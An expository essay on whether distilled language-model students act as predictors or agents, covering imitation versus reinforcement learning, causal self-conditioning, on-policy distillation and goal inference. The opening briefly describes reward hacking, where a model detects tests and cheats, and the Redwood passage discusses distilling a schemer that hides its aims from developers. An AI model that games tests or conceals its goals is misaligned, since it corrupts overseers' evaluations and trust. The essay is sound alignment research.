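### Less reinforcement learning at equal capability

Alignment researchers disagree about whether a model trained with less reinforcement learning is safer than an equally capable one trained with more. Those who favor less argue that reinforcement learning leaves the model more freedom than imitation does. A reward for passing a program's tests doesn't depend on how the model passes them, so training may reinforce code that detects the tests and cheats. Imitation specifies every token, and an accurate imitator has no reason to invent strategies that its demonstrator would never use.

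However, imitation and reinforcement learning can be converted into each other. Rewarding a model at each token for matching a stored text would amount to imitation. A developer could also train a policy with rewards and then train another model to imitate it, as DeepSeek did. If the teacher had learned to cheat on tests and the filter had missed it, the traces would teach the student how to cheat, step by step. Imitation also loses part of its apparent advantage when models are compared at equal capability, because useful work may require planning and persistence, which some part of training has to supply. Without reinforcement learning, a developer may need a larger and more knowledgeable model to do the same work, which brings its own risks.

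Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, answer six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity. Their conclusion is about imitating humans, so it gives little reassurance about a copy of a model trained with reinforcement learning. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, by contrast, argues that a competent imitator of a planner's decisions should develop an approximate planning process of its own.

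Even when the demonstrator is trustworthy, a prediction of its policy is a poor substitute for the policy itself in some uses. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) examines reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for diverging from a trusted policy. It finds that this safeguard becomes unreliable when a Bayesian predictor of the trusted policy replaces the policy itself.

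Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* describes a possible safety benefit of distillation. Suppose reinforcement learning has produced a coherent schemer, meaning a model that consistently hides its own aims from its developers. A student distilled from it might behave like a random draw from many possible schemers, which all act alike on the distillation data but differ elsewhere. Redwood Research thinks such a student might be substantially safer than a single coherent schemer. The benefit depends on the copy being imperfect, because a student that acted like the teacher in every situation would be just as coherent.

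### When a predictor treats its own output as evidence

Predicting and acting also differ formally. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain the difference in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside, and it correctly predicts a prize after each of the expert's choices. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and, because the expert was never wrong, predicts a prize with certainty, even though the true chance is one half.

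The mistake lies in how the model updates its estimate of the hidden fact θ, here the position of the prize, after an action a:

$$P(\theta\mid a) = \frac{P(a\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(a\mid\theta')\,P(\theta')}, \qquad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta)$$

The first formula is correct when someone who knew θ chose the action, and the second when the model chose it without knowing θ. The notation do(a), from the theory of causation, marks an action as an intervention, which carries no information about the facts that came before it.

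Suppose a student is writing a proof and the hidden fact is whether the author knows a certain lemma. The student's initial estimate is 0.6. An author who knows the lemma asserts it with probability 0.95, and one who doesn't asserts it with probability 0.1. If the student itself writes the assertion and then treats it as the author's, its estimate becomes

$$\frac{0.6\times 0.95}{0.6\times 0.95+0.4\times 0.1} = \frac{0.57}{0.61} \approx 0.93$$

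The student has learned nothing, so the estimate should have stayed at 0.6. Because the estimate rose, the student will restate or rely on the lemma in the rest of the proof as confidently as someone who knows it.

The student's behavior is exactly right as imitation of text. It asserts the lemma in 61% of its attempts, and its estimate of the probability that the lemma is true then rises to 0.93. In the other 39%, the estimate falls to 0.08. The average is still 0.6, and the finished proofs have the same mix of confident and hesitant authors as the training data. This is a problem only when something outside the text, such as an answer key, depends on whether the lemma is true.

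In another example, Ortega and colleagues simulated an imitator choosing among five slot machines. The expert it imitates picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out on 75% of plays and the others on 25%. If the imitator treats its own choice of a machine as evidence, it multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, relative to any other, by six. A loss should divide those odds by three, so they double even when the machine pays nothing. Of three simulated imitators that made this mistake, two settled on a wrong machine within twenty rounds, while all three that treated their choices as interventions came to favour the best one.

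A distilled student may avoid this mistake. Human authors rely on memories and observations that never reach the page, whereas a teacher model's probabilities depend only on the problem and the text so far, both of which the student sees. Ortega and colleagues note that conditioning on one's own actions does no harm when there are no hidden factors. A student that matched the teacher exactly would also handle its own output as the teacher does. Douglas and colleagues show that retraining a model on its own actions can remove the mistake, and reinforcement learning trained the teacher in much the same way. This favours the view that an ideal copy is an agent, since it would not make a mistake typical of predictors that act.

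A small student has less protection because it can't store everything the teacher knows. Whether the teacher knows a lemma is fixed by the teacher's weights, but it can still be hidden from the student. In a trace written without tools, everything after the problem statement is also the student's own output, so no outside observation corrects a false start. A check helps only if the student actually redoes the calculation.

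Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy they call counterfactual teaching. The learner acts, and the expert then reveals what it would have done in the same situation. The learner's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action. A fixed set of demonstrations can't supply this signal when there are hidden factors, even if it contains every possible sequence. On-policy distillation comes close, because the teacher scores text that the student wrote.

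### Planning ahead in preference-trained models

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) provides some early evidence on whether acting and predicting conflict. It compares base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with versions trained on human preferences through RLHF. The RLHF models predicted text worse on all nine collections tested, including chat data that resembled their own training material, and remained worse after further next-token training on those collections.

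On their own text, the RLHF models gave their most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, against less than 0.7 for the base models. When Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to one prompt, they found long passages that recurred word for word and in the same order in many of them. They call these anchor spans and suggest that they work as an implicit outline. They also trained a linear readout on the internal activations of a seven-billion-parameter model to predict tokens up to three places beyond the next one. Its predictions were more accurate for the RLHF model than for the base model. Li and colleagues infer a trade-off in which an agent has to make its own future predictable to carry out a plan, while a predictor has to preserve all the uncertainty in other people's text.

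These findings can't classify a distilled student, partly because the models are old and had not trained on long reasoning traces, but more basically because a perfect predictor of an RLHF model would give the same 0.9 to the same tokens and produce the same anchor spans. The readout result is also ambiguous. Li and colleagues accept that the RLHF model's future tokens are easier to guess partly because its text is more predictable, and readouts from the base model even predicted the RLHF model's text better than readouts from the RLHF model predicted the base model's text. Weaker prediction of ordinary text doesn't separate agents from predictors either, because a student trained only on mathematics can get worse at predicting web pages.

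### Where the teacher blunders

A better test is to compare two chess networks, one trained to predict a grandmaster's moves and the other trained through self-play to win. They may choose the same move in most positions, so the test should use positions where the grandmaster tends to go wrong. If the grandmaster misses a certain knight fork 30% of the time, an accurate predictor should make the same mistake 30% of the time, even if it could work out the better move. The network trained to win should avoid the mistake whenever it can detect it.

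The same test would work on a reasoning model. In the problem about S₁₂, 289 also equals 17 × 17, which gives n = 0 and has to be ruled out. Suppose the teacher fails to rule out such cases in a quarter of its attempts at similar problems, while the student's starting model almost always rules them out. After distillation, a student that is a predictor should start failing about a quarter of the time, while one that aims at the right answer should still almost always rule them out.

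If the student played to win where its teacher blunders, that would be strong evidence against the predictor view. Copying the blunder would fit the predictor view, but it would also fit the claim that equal policies make equal agents, since making mistakes doesn't make the teacher any less of an agent. It would count only against the stronger claim that the student has an aim of its own, beyond the habits it took from the teacher.

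The experimenter would have to sample from the student's unaltered probabilities. Always taking the most likely token would eliminate an error that the teacher makes a quarter of the time, so a pure predictor would appear to be trying to succeed. The training traces would also have to include the teacher's failures. DeepSeek's filter left few of these, though its students did see false starts that the teacher later corrected. If a student made those false starts at the teacher's rate, on steps that the student got right immediately before distillation, it would be behaving like a predictor.

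## The case that only the internal computation decides

On the third view, whether a student is a predictor or an agent depends on the computation that produces its outputs. A student that makes its teacher's blunders at the teacher's rate might be modelling the teacher, or it might have learned the same faulty method and be using it. The loss and the blunder test can't distinguish these possibilities, because both depend only on outputs.

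### One loss, many algorithms

Networks that give the stored traces the same probabilities have the same loss, even if they would write different things elsewhere. In the trace about S₁₂, for example, the teacher lists the factor pairs of 289. One network could recall the pairs from a memorised list, and another could divide 289 by each prime in turn. A third could, in principle, compare several continuations internally and write the one most likely to lead to a correct answer. All three can write the same tokens on this trace. Given 8633, which is not on the memorised list, the first network has nothing to recall, while the second can still work towards 89 × 97.

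In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, because its designer already did the searching. Similarly, training can make a network good at reaching correct answers without making it an optimiser. Training selects networks by their outputs, so it can produce either a set of well-tuned habits or a real search procedure, depending on which it finds first.

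The loss isn't the only influence on which computation training finds. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, so it reaches some algorithms more easily than others, and networks tend towards simple solutions. DeepSeek's students, which trained on the traces only briefly, may well have recombined methods they already had. Anyone who defends the predictor view on grounds of simplicity is also arguing about which computation training is likely to find, and so accepts that the loss alone doesn't determine it.

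Scott Alexander makes a broader version of the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that next-token prediction describes the process that shaped a network, not what goes on inside it. Evolution selected human brains for reproduction, but a person doing a sum thinks about carrying the one, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. Alexander also cites Anthropic researchers' work tracing how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will end. Claude represents quantities such as the number of characters already in the line as positions along helices in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the helices.

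This refutes the idea that a language model just looks up how often one token follows another. It is weaker evidence against the more careful predictor view, since a network that rotates helices to work out where a line will break is still estimating the next token. A computation would count against that view if it were directed at something other than predicting the next token, such as reaching a correct answer.

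### Search in the network and search on the page

Whether a network gains much from searching while it runs depends on the task. The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues offers a toy model of this. Suppose that training has a total of P bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of options, and that the task contains N kinds of problem, each needing its own strategy. Training can tune a strategy for each kind, or it can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of search for itself on every problem. The best amount of search is

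$$x^* = \arg\max_x\left[\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\right]$$

If f(x) is x² and P is large enough, the network should do N/2 bits of its own search, where N is the number of kinds of problem. That means 5 bits for ten kinds and 50 bits for a hundred. Contest mathematics is varied, so on this model it favours search, though the paper admits many of its assumptions are questionable. The paper also suggests that learning to predict people, who optimise, may lead a network to develop machinery it can then use to optimise for itself. Learning to predict a teacher that optimises could have the same effect.

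A network can do only a limited amount of computation before it must produce a token, which works against internal search. A reasoning model can ease this limit by writing intermediate results in its trace and referring back to them. When the teacher drops its geometric picture of S₁₂ for Lagrange multipliers, some of the search happens in the trace. A student could reproduce such a search with only a good sense of what kind of step tends to come next. The student and its text together would be searching, though nothing inside the network would have to represent the objective.

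It is unclear whether this counts as internal search under the 2019 definition. If it does, nearly every competent student is an optimiser, and if it doesn't, researchers have to look for the objective in the activations behind single tokens. Hubinger and colleagues accept that there is no general and precise definition of an optimiser, and they are unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. This is a weakness in the third view, under which researchers have to look inside the network before anyone has agreed on what they would need to find.

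### On-policy distillation as a test case

On-policy distillation shows what goes wrong when the training objective supplies the label. Its loss is the KL divergence from student to teacher, known as the reverse divergence. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, expand this divergence at a point h in the text:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid h)\big) = -\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\log \pi_T(a\mid h)\big] + H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h)\big)\Big)$$

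The left side is smallest when the bracket is largest. The bracket contains an expected reward, which is the teacher's log probability for the token the student generates, and a bonus for entropy. The entropy bonus makes the best student match the teacher instead of always generating the teacher's most probable token. With a uniform reference model, a β of 1 and a reward of log π_T, the reweighting formula for reinforcement learning also gives π_T as the ideal policy.

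Suppose the teacher again writes "12" 80% of the time and "Wait" 20%, while the student's figures are 95% and 5%. Each token the student writes gets a weight of log π_T − log π_θ, which is −0.17 for "12" and +1.39 for "Wait". Training therefore makes "Wait" more likely. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, show how closely this resembles reward training. For the score z_j that the network gives to token j before it turns scores into probabilities, both methods produce an expected update of the form

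$$p_j\,(f_j - \bar f), \qquad \bar f = \sum_k p_k f_k$$

where p_j is the student's probability for the token. In reinforcement learning, f_j is the chance of reaching a correct answer after writing token j. In on-policy distillation, it is the log ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's.

Ordinary distillation minimises the divergence in the opposite direction and looks like plain prediction. But Zucchet and Linderman (2026) point out in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that both divergences have the same global minimum, where the student equals the teacher. Close to that minimum, their gradients also agree to first order. Suppose a student is large enough to copy its teacher exactly and the stored traces are unfiltered. The same weights then minimise both losses. Anyone who classifies a model by its training objective must call one copy of these weights a predictor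 and the other the product of reinforcement learning, and so perhaps an agent, although the two copies are identical.

The two methods may produce different networks with the same outputs. Those networks would differ in what they compute, and only examining them could reveal the difference.

The reward form is also misleading because, in the version that Cui and colleagues study, each token gets credit only for its own score and none for its effect on later tokens. Zucchet and Linderman describe this shortcut as the usual practice. Such training does no more than imitation to make the student account for a token's consequences. An update can also have the form of reinforcement learning but have very little to do with correctness. Armandpour and colleagues compared distillation updates with the updates that would most increase the chance of a correct answer, using two small Qwen3 students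 on two question-answering benchmarks. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the plain averages were below 0.02 on successful attempts and below 0.06 on failed ones.

### Students that can't copy the teacher

The student reaches the shared minimum only if it has enough capacity and is trained to the exact optimum. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that these conditions rarely hold for language models. When they fail, the direction of the divergence matters.

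Suppose the teacher opens a problem with algebra 49% of the time, a wild guess 2% of the time and geometry 49% of the time, so its probabilities are (0.49, 0.02, 0.49). Suppose also that a small student can manage only a flat distribution or a peaked one. The divergences and entropies, in nats, are:

| Student | Teacher to student (ordinary distillation) | Student to teacher (on-policy distillation) | Student's entropy |
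|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1.10 |
| Peaked: (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) | 1.24 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

The flat student, which covers both of the teacher's methods but guesses a third of the time, scores better under ordinary distillation. The peaked student, which rarely guesses but almost never uses geometry, scores better under the reverse divergence. Zucchet and Linderman prove that a student at an optimum of ordinary distillation has, on average, the teacher's entropy plus the remaining divergence, so a student that fails to match its teacher in this way is more uncertain than the teacher. The flat student's entropy is 1.10, which is the teacher's 0.78 plus a remaining divergence of 0.32.

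Trained models show differences of this kind. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a 546-million-parameter student of a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher had a loss on text of 2.42 nats per token after training with the ordinary divergence and 2.70 with the reverse one. With more than one teacher, the two divergences can have different targets even for a student of unlimited capacity. Di, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* that the ordinary divergence leads to a weighted average of the teachers' distributions, and the reverse one to a normalised geometric mean. Suppose an expert gives the right one of four answers a probability of 0.97 and the rest 0.01 each, while another teacher gives each answer 0.25. If the teachers are weighted equally, the student's ideal probability for the right answer is 0.61 with the ordinary divergence and 0.77 with the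 reverse one. Di and colleagues suggest treating the student's starting model as an additional teacher, so the targets may also differ for students with one official teacher.

Cui and colleagues describe two runs of on-policy distillation. In the first, the student was DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, and the teacher was a version of that model with further reinforcement learning. The student's accuracy on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, but it solved nothing that its starting model couldn't also solve in up to 1,024 attempts. In the second run, a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters learned from a four-billion-parameter teacher. By the end, 99.4% of the student's responses ran into the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with 2.1% and none for the teacher. Yet the student had come to favour responses that the teacher scored highly,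 presumably because the teacher also assigns high probability to repetition once a text has begun to repeat. Describing this student as a predictor of its teacher would give a poor idea of how it behaves, even though its loss is lowest when it matches the teacher's distribution.

Besides size, a teacher's extra information can hinder copying. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) used teachers that could see a solution the student couldn't. The training penalised words that signal reconsideration, which a teacher without the solution would have supported. Students checked their work and backtracked less, and their accuracy fell by up to 17% in relative terms.

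These results partly support the first view, because the objective affects what a limited student becomes and is therefore evidence about its internals. But the effect doesn't correspond to the difference between predictors and agents. The student with concentrated probabilities looks more decisive, and Li and colleagues had associated such concentration with acting. However, Zucchet and Linderman found that the low entropy of on-policy students comes from the reverse divergence, which takes the two distributions in the opposite order, and not from training on their own text.

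### "Agent" as a useful description

A deflationary version of this debate denies that there is a hidden fact to find. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls it taking the intentional stance when someone predicts a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The stance is worth taking when it predicts better, or more cheaply, than a mechanical description. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by a goal it pursues with occasional errors. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then gives

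$$P(\text{agent}\mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities that a mixture of agents and a mixture of devices give to the observed behaviour.

The test case was a triangle that moves around a grid with four balloons. When it ran in circles, the device description fit better by about 19 nats. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description fit better by 6.85 nats, or odds of more than 900 to 1. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. If the agents in the mixture could change goals, the agent description fit better, with 30 nats of surprise against 64 for the device description. If they had to keep one goal, it fit worse, with 92 nats against 64. Whether the path was classified as an agent's or a device's therefore depended on which agents the observer had considered.

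AlphaGo's policy network plays strong Go without any tree search, so it need not be an optimiser under the 2019 definition. Orseau and colleagues nonetheless consider it a good case for the intentional stance, because "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. By the same reasoning, "it is trying to solve the problem" is a convenient description of a distilled student for most people. For DeepSeek, which could run the teacher, "it writes what the teacher would write" may be nearly as convenient and more accurate about mistakes. The two observers need not agree. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further and questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle, since a single system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

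The reply is that two descriptions can fit everything seen so far but imply different behavior in a new situation. Dennett's thermostat is equally easy to describe as a switch that turns on the heating below 20 degrees or as an agent that wants the room near 20 degrees. If someone disconnects the heater, the switch just stays on, while an agent with the means would look for another source of heat. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) accepts much of Dennett's stance but also examines a policy's internals, and it notes the related idea that goal-directed models should adapt well to unfamiliar settings.

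A deflationist can answer that we should wait for the new behaviour and choose whichever description fits it. That is good enough for a thermostat. But if a model's failure in a new situation could be harmful, people need to predict its behaviour beforehand, so evidence about its internal computation is useful even if "agent" is only a convenient label. This seems the most defensible form of the third view, because it assumes no deep fact about agency, only that computations with the same outputs can generalise differently.

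### What each position predicts

The three positions come from works on language models or learned systems in general, so the table applies their claims to distilled students. Probing means reading information from a network's activations, usually with a simple model trained to do so. Traits are tendencies unrelated to the problems in the traces, such as a preference or a bias.

| Test | The objective makes it a predictor | An equal policy makes it an agent | The internal computation decides |
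|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for goals | Readouts find estimates of the author's goal, which shift with the text | No particular result, since only the policy matters | The student is an agent if it represents a goal and altering the goal redirects its choices |
| Changed environments | The student writes what its teacher would probably write there, mistakes included | The student succeeds where its policy still matches a successful teacher's | A student that searches adapts, and one that relies on habits may fail despite equal earlier scores |
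| Transfer of reasoning | The student learns whatever helps to predict the traces, within its capacity | Skill and errors approach the teacher's as the policies converge | Equal scores may hide different methods, which changes to the problem or trace could expose |
| Transfer of traits | Traits pass on if they affect the traces, and show mainly in similar contexts | Traits pass on wherever the policies match | Transfer depends on what training changed inside, so visible traces may be a poor guide |

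## When predicting an agent requires representing its goals

If a student is a predictor, we might expect a readout from its activations to find an estimate of the goal of the text's author. Whether the next-token loss pushes a network to form such an estimate depends on how much authors' goals differ. A good predictor has to infer these goals from the text when they differ and are unstated, but not when all authors pursue the same goal.

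### Two possible goals

In a simple example, an agent walks along a line towards a goal, and a coin toss at the start of each episode decides whether the goal is at the left or right end. Each step takes the agent towards the goal with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. A predictor receives only the steps, written as a string of the words "left" and "right", and gives a probability for the next step.

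Before the first step, the best prediction for "right" is 0.5. One step to the right raises the probability that the goal is on the right to 0.9, so the best prediction for another is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two steps to the right, the goal is on the right with probability 0.81/0.82, or 98.8%, and the prediction rises to 0.89. In general, if the agent has taken k more steps to the right than to the left,

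$$P(\text{right next}) = 0.1 + 0.8\times\frac{9^k}{9^k+1}$$

Each value of k gives a different prediction, so an optimal predictor must track k or something equivalent. Since k also determines the probability of each goal, tracking k amounts to having a belief about the goal. This belief is a simple case of a belief state in computational mechanics.

Predictors that use less of the agent's history have a higher loss. One that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats per step. One that uses only the previous step, and assigns probability 0.82 to the agent repeating it, has a loss of 0.47. After three steps to the right and one to the left, for example, it predicts another step to the left, although the agent will go right with probability 0.89. With the full count of steps in each direction, the loss falls towards 0.33, the same as for a predictor that is given the goal in advance.

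*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that web text has a similar structure. Each document has an author whose beliefs and desires affect how it continues, but the model never observes them. Andreas illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia written by three types of author, who accept one set of facts, another set, or both. A small network trained only to predict the articles learned to encode which type of author wrote each one, and a linear readout could identify the type with 98% accuracy.

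The walking agent shows that a predictor may need a hidden variable, but not that the variable has to be a goal. Someone who picked one of two weighted coins and flipped it repeatedly would produce the same strings, and k would be evidence of which coin they picked. Andreas suggests that a desire is roughly whatever part of an agent's state predicts its actions but is independent of its observations, and the choice of coin also fits that description. The predictor has to see the agent in situations where the same goal calls for different moves to tell a goal from a habit.

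### When the goal stays the same

Now suppose the goal is always on the right. The best predictor gives "right" a probability of 0.9 at every step, whatever came before, so it reaches the minimum loss of 0.33 without any memory. The agent pursues its goal just as reliably as before, but the predictor no longer needs a variable for the goal.

The incentive to represent an agent's goal weakens as the goal varies less, and disappears when the goal stops varying. If the goal is on the right in 99% of episodes, a predictor that ignores the past gives "right" a probability of 0.892. Tracking the goal would lower its loss by at most 0.017 nats per step, about a twentieth of the 0.37 possible when the two goals are equally likely.

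A goal can also vary between episodes but be stated at the start of each one, so that the predictor has to remember it but doesn't have to infer it. This is the case with mathematics problems. In the problem about S₁₂, the quantity to find is n, which is 12, and a student that lost track of the question could easily predict the sum, 145, instead. The student therefore has to represent which quantity to find. That is different from representing the teacher's aim of answering correctly, which isn't in any problem statement and hardly changes from one problem to the next.

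### Tables and planners

On an open line with a fixed goal to the agent's right, the best move is always to go right. With obstacles, the best move depends on where they are. In a grid of 25 squares with the goal always in the same corner and walls on five other squares, a predictor has to predict which way the agent will try to go from each of the remaining 19.

It could store a table of moves. There are four directions, so each move takes two bits and each layout of walls takes 38. Alternatively, it could store the position of the goal, which takes five bits, and a planner, meaning a program that finds the shortest path around whatever walls it is given. If the planner takes 2,000 bits, the two descriptions have these lengths for K layouts:

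$$L_{\text{table}} = 38K, \qquad L_{\text{planner}} = 2{,}000 + 5$$

The planner is shorter than a table once there are 53 or more layouts. There are 42,504 ways to place five walls, and a table for all of them would take 1.6 million bits, about 800 times as many as the planner. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) likewise notes that a reward function usually describes a task much more briefly than a policy does, especially when the task involves planning.

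The planner also shows how a goal differs from a habit. Changing the five bits that store the goal redirects the predicted moves in every layout at once. A table has no entry for the goal, so redirecting its predictions would mean editing its thousands of moves separately.

However, a model can fit a finite training set without learning the shorter description. If the training text covers 200 layouts, a table of 7,600 bits can give the same probabilities as the planner at every step, so their training losses are equal. They differ only on new layouts, where the table has no entry. If the table gives each direction a probability of 0.25 there, its loss is 1.39 nats per step, while the planner's stays at 0.43. New layouts don't contribute to the training loss, so only networks' tendency to learn simple solutions favours the planner. With 40 layouts, even that tendency might favour the table,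 which would need only 1,520 bits.

These bit counts are only a rough guide to what gradient descent will produce. It might produce a rule of thumb, such as heading for the corner and turning left at walls, which is shorter than a planner and works in many layouts. The loss is higher where the rule fails, so longer training on varied layouts would tend to improve or replace it. But if the agent itself follows a rule of thumb, that rule predicts it best, and a planner would wrongly predict detours that the agent never finds.

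A network that plans towards a fixed goal might still not store the goal separately. Its search could have the goal built into every step, much as a route-finder made for one destination needs no field for entering an address. In that case, an experimenter could not redirect the network by changing any single part of it. Training a readout of the goal would also be difficult, because it requires examples in which the goal differs.

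### Many goals for the same behaviour

Here, an agent's goal is the outcome or reward function that its choices promote. Behaviour alone can narrow the goal only to the set of reward functions that would lead to the same choices. These all give the same predictions, so a network's next-token loss is the same whichever one it represents.

The simplest ambiguity concerns scale, because doubling every reward leaves the best choices unchanged. DeepSeek's training method was also insensitive to scale. It scored each attempt relative to its group, so total rewards of 10 and 4 would have led to the same updates as 1 and 0. An observer can learn somewhat more from an agent that makes random errors, but the size of its rewards and the amount of noise in its choices can still offset each other. In a common model of noisy choice, the odds of going right over left are e^{βΔ}, where Δ is the advantage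 of going right and β measures how reliably the agent acts on it. If the agent has a 90% chance of going right, an observer can infer that βΔ is about 2.2, but not β and Δ separately.

A less obvious ambiguity comes from what reinforcement learning researchers call potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that the best policies stay the same under the change

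$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number, as long as it is zero once the task is over, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts future rewards. If Q(s,a) is the total reward that the agent can expect after taking a in s and choosing well from then on, the change has the effect

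$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

This lowers the value of every action available in a given state by the same amount, so the best action is still the best.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on this result, describes what can happen with other kinds of bonus. Researchers training an agent to ride a bicycle rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. A potential-based bonus avoids this by subtracting, when the agent moves away, whatever it added when the agent approached. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the rewards other than rescaling them or adding a potential-based bonus can alter the best policy.

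The same ambiguity arises in reasoning. Suppose a teacher gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, with no discounting, and let Φ be its current chance of success, say 0.5 when it starts on S₁₂ and 0.9 once it has derived √(n⁴ + 289). The shaped reward is then 0.4 for the derivation, followed by 0.1 for ending with 12 or −0.9 for ending with a wrong answer. A reasoner that values only the final answer and one that values each bit of progress for its own sake would have the same best policy, so a student can't learn from the traces which kind its teacher is.

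An agent's behaviour also gives little information about situations it never meets. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much various kinds of data reveal about an agent's goal, assuming unlimited amounts of each. Perfectly chosen actions show which options are best but not by how much. Noisy choices reveal more if the observer knows the level of noise, since an agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. DeepSeek's filter therefore removed some evidence about the teacher's goal when it removed wrong answers.

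Skalse and colleagues also prove that a reward function can fit behaviour perfectly in one environment and be almost arbitrary in another where actions have different effects. Two reward functions could both fit every mathematical trace but imply different behaviour once a student has access to a web browser. Data from several environments reduces the ambiguity, but a dataset of mostly written solutions offers limited variety.

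All of this assumes that the agent is competent, or at least that its errors follow a known pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption and describe an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The agent that usually walks right might want to go right and occasionally slip, or want to go left and nearly always choose badly.

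Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude the seemingly absurd second reading. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of its reward adds almost nothing to the length of the description. A planner that ignores its reward and outputs the observed policy, combined with a reward of zero everywhere, is among the simplest descriptions. This is compatible with the comparison of tables and planners, because a preference for simplicity can favour a short program over a long list of moves without settling which part of the program to call the goal. People settle that with assumptions about what reasonable behaviour looks like, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone can't supply these assumptions.

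DeepSeek published the rewards it used to train R1, so there is outside evidence about R1's goal, but some doubt remains about which goal the training instilled. If the reference answer for the S₁₂ problem had been 13 by mistake, training would have favoured 13. The goals "give the correct answer" and "give the answer in the reference" lead to the same answer on almost every problem, and where they differ, the filter would have kept the traces that matched the reference.

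### Models of the world without goals

A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that capable agents have to learn about their environment. It concerns agents that receive a goal as an input and choose their actions accordingly. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The theorem applies to an agent if, for every such goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

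The theorem then says that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. For n greater than 1, the error is at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With P = 0.3, a failure rate of 10% and goals of up to 101 subgoals, the estimate is within 0.07 of the truth. The theorem applies however the agent was built or trained, but it requires an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent must see the full state and always act the same way in the same circumstances. The transition probabilities must stay constant over time, and every state must be reachable from every other.

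The proof infers the estimate from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.3. The agent can succeed either by pressing button A and then having the door open at most k times in ten pulls, or by pressing button B and then having it open more than k times. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, and of at most three, 65%. A good agent therefore presses B when k is 2 and A when k is 3, which suggests a probability of around 0.3. More pulls give a finer estimate.

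This method works only with goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the next state even when its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

The result complements planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a model of the environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model of the environment. Richens and colleagues recover the model from a policy and its goals. Since the experimenter supplies the goals, the theorem can't show that the agent has any of its own. The theorem does show that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but Richens and colleagues point out that the agent may not use this information to plan.

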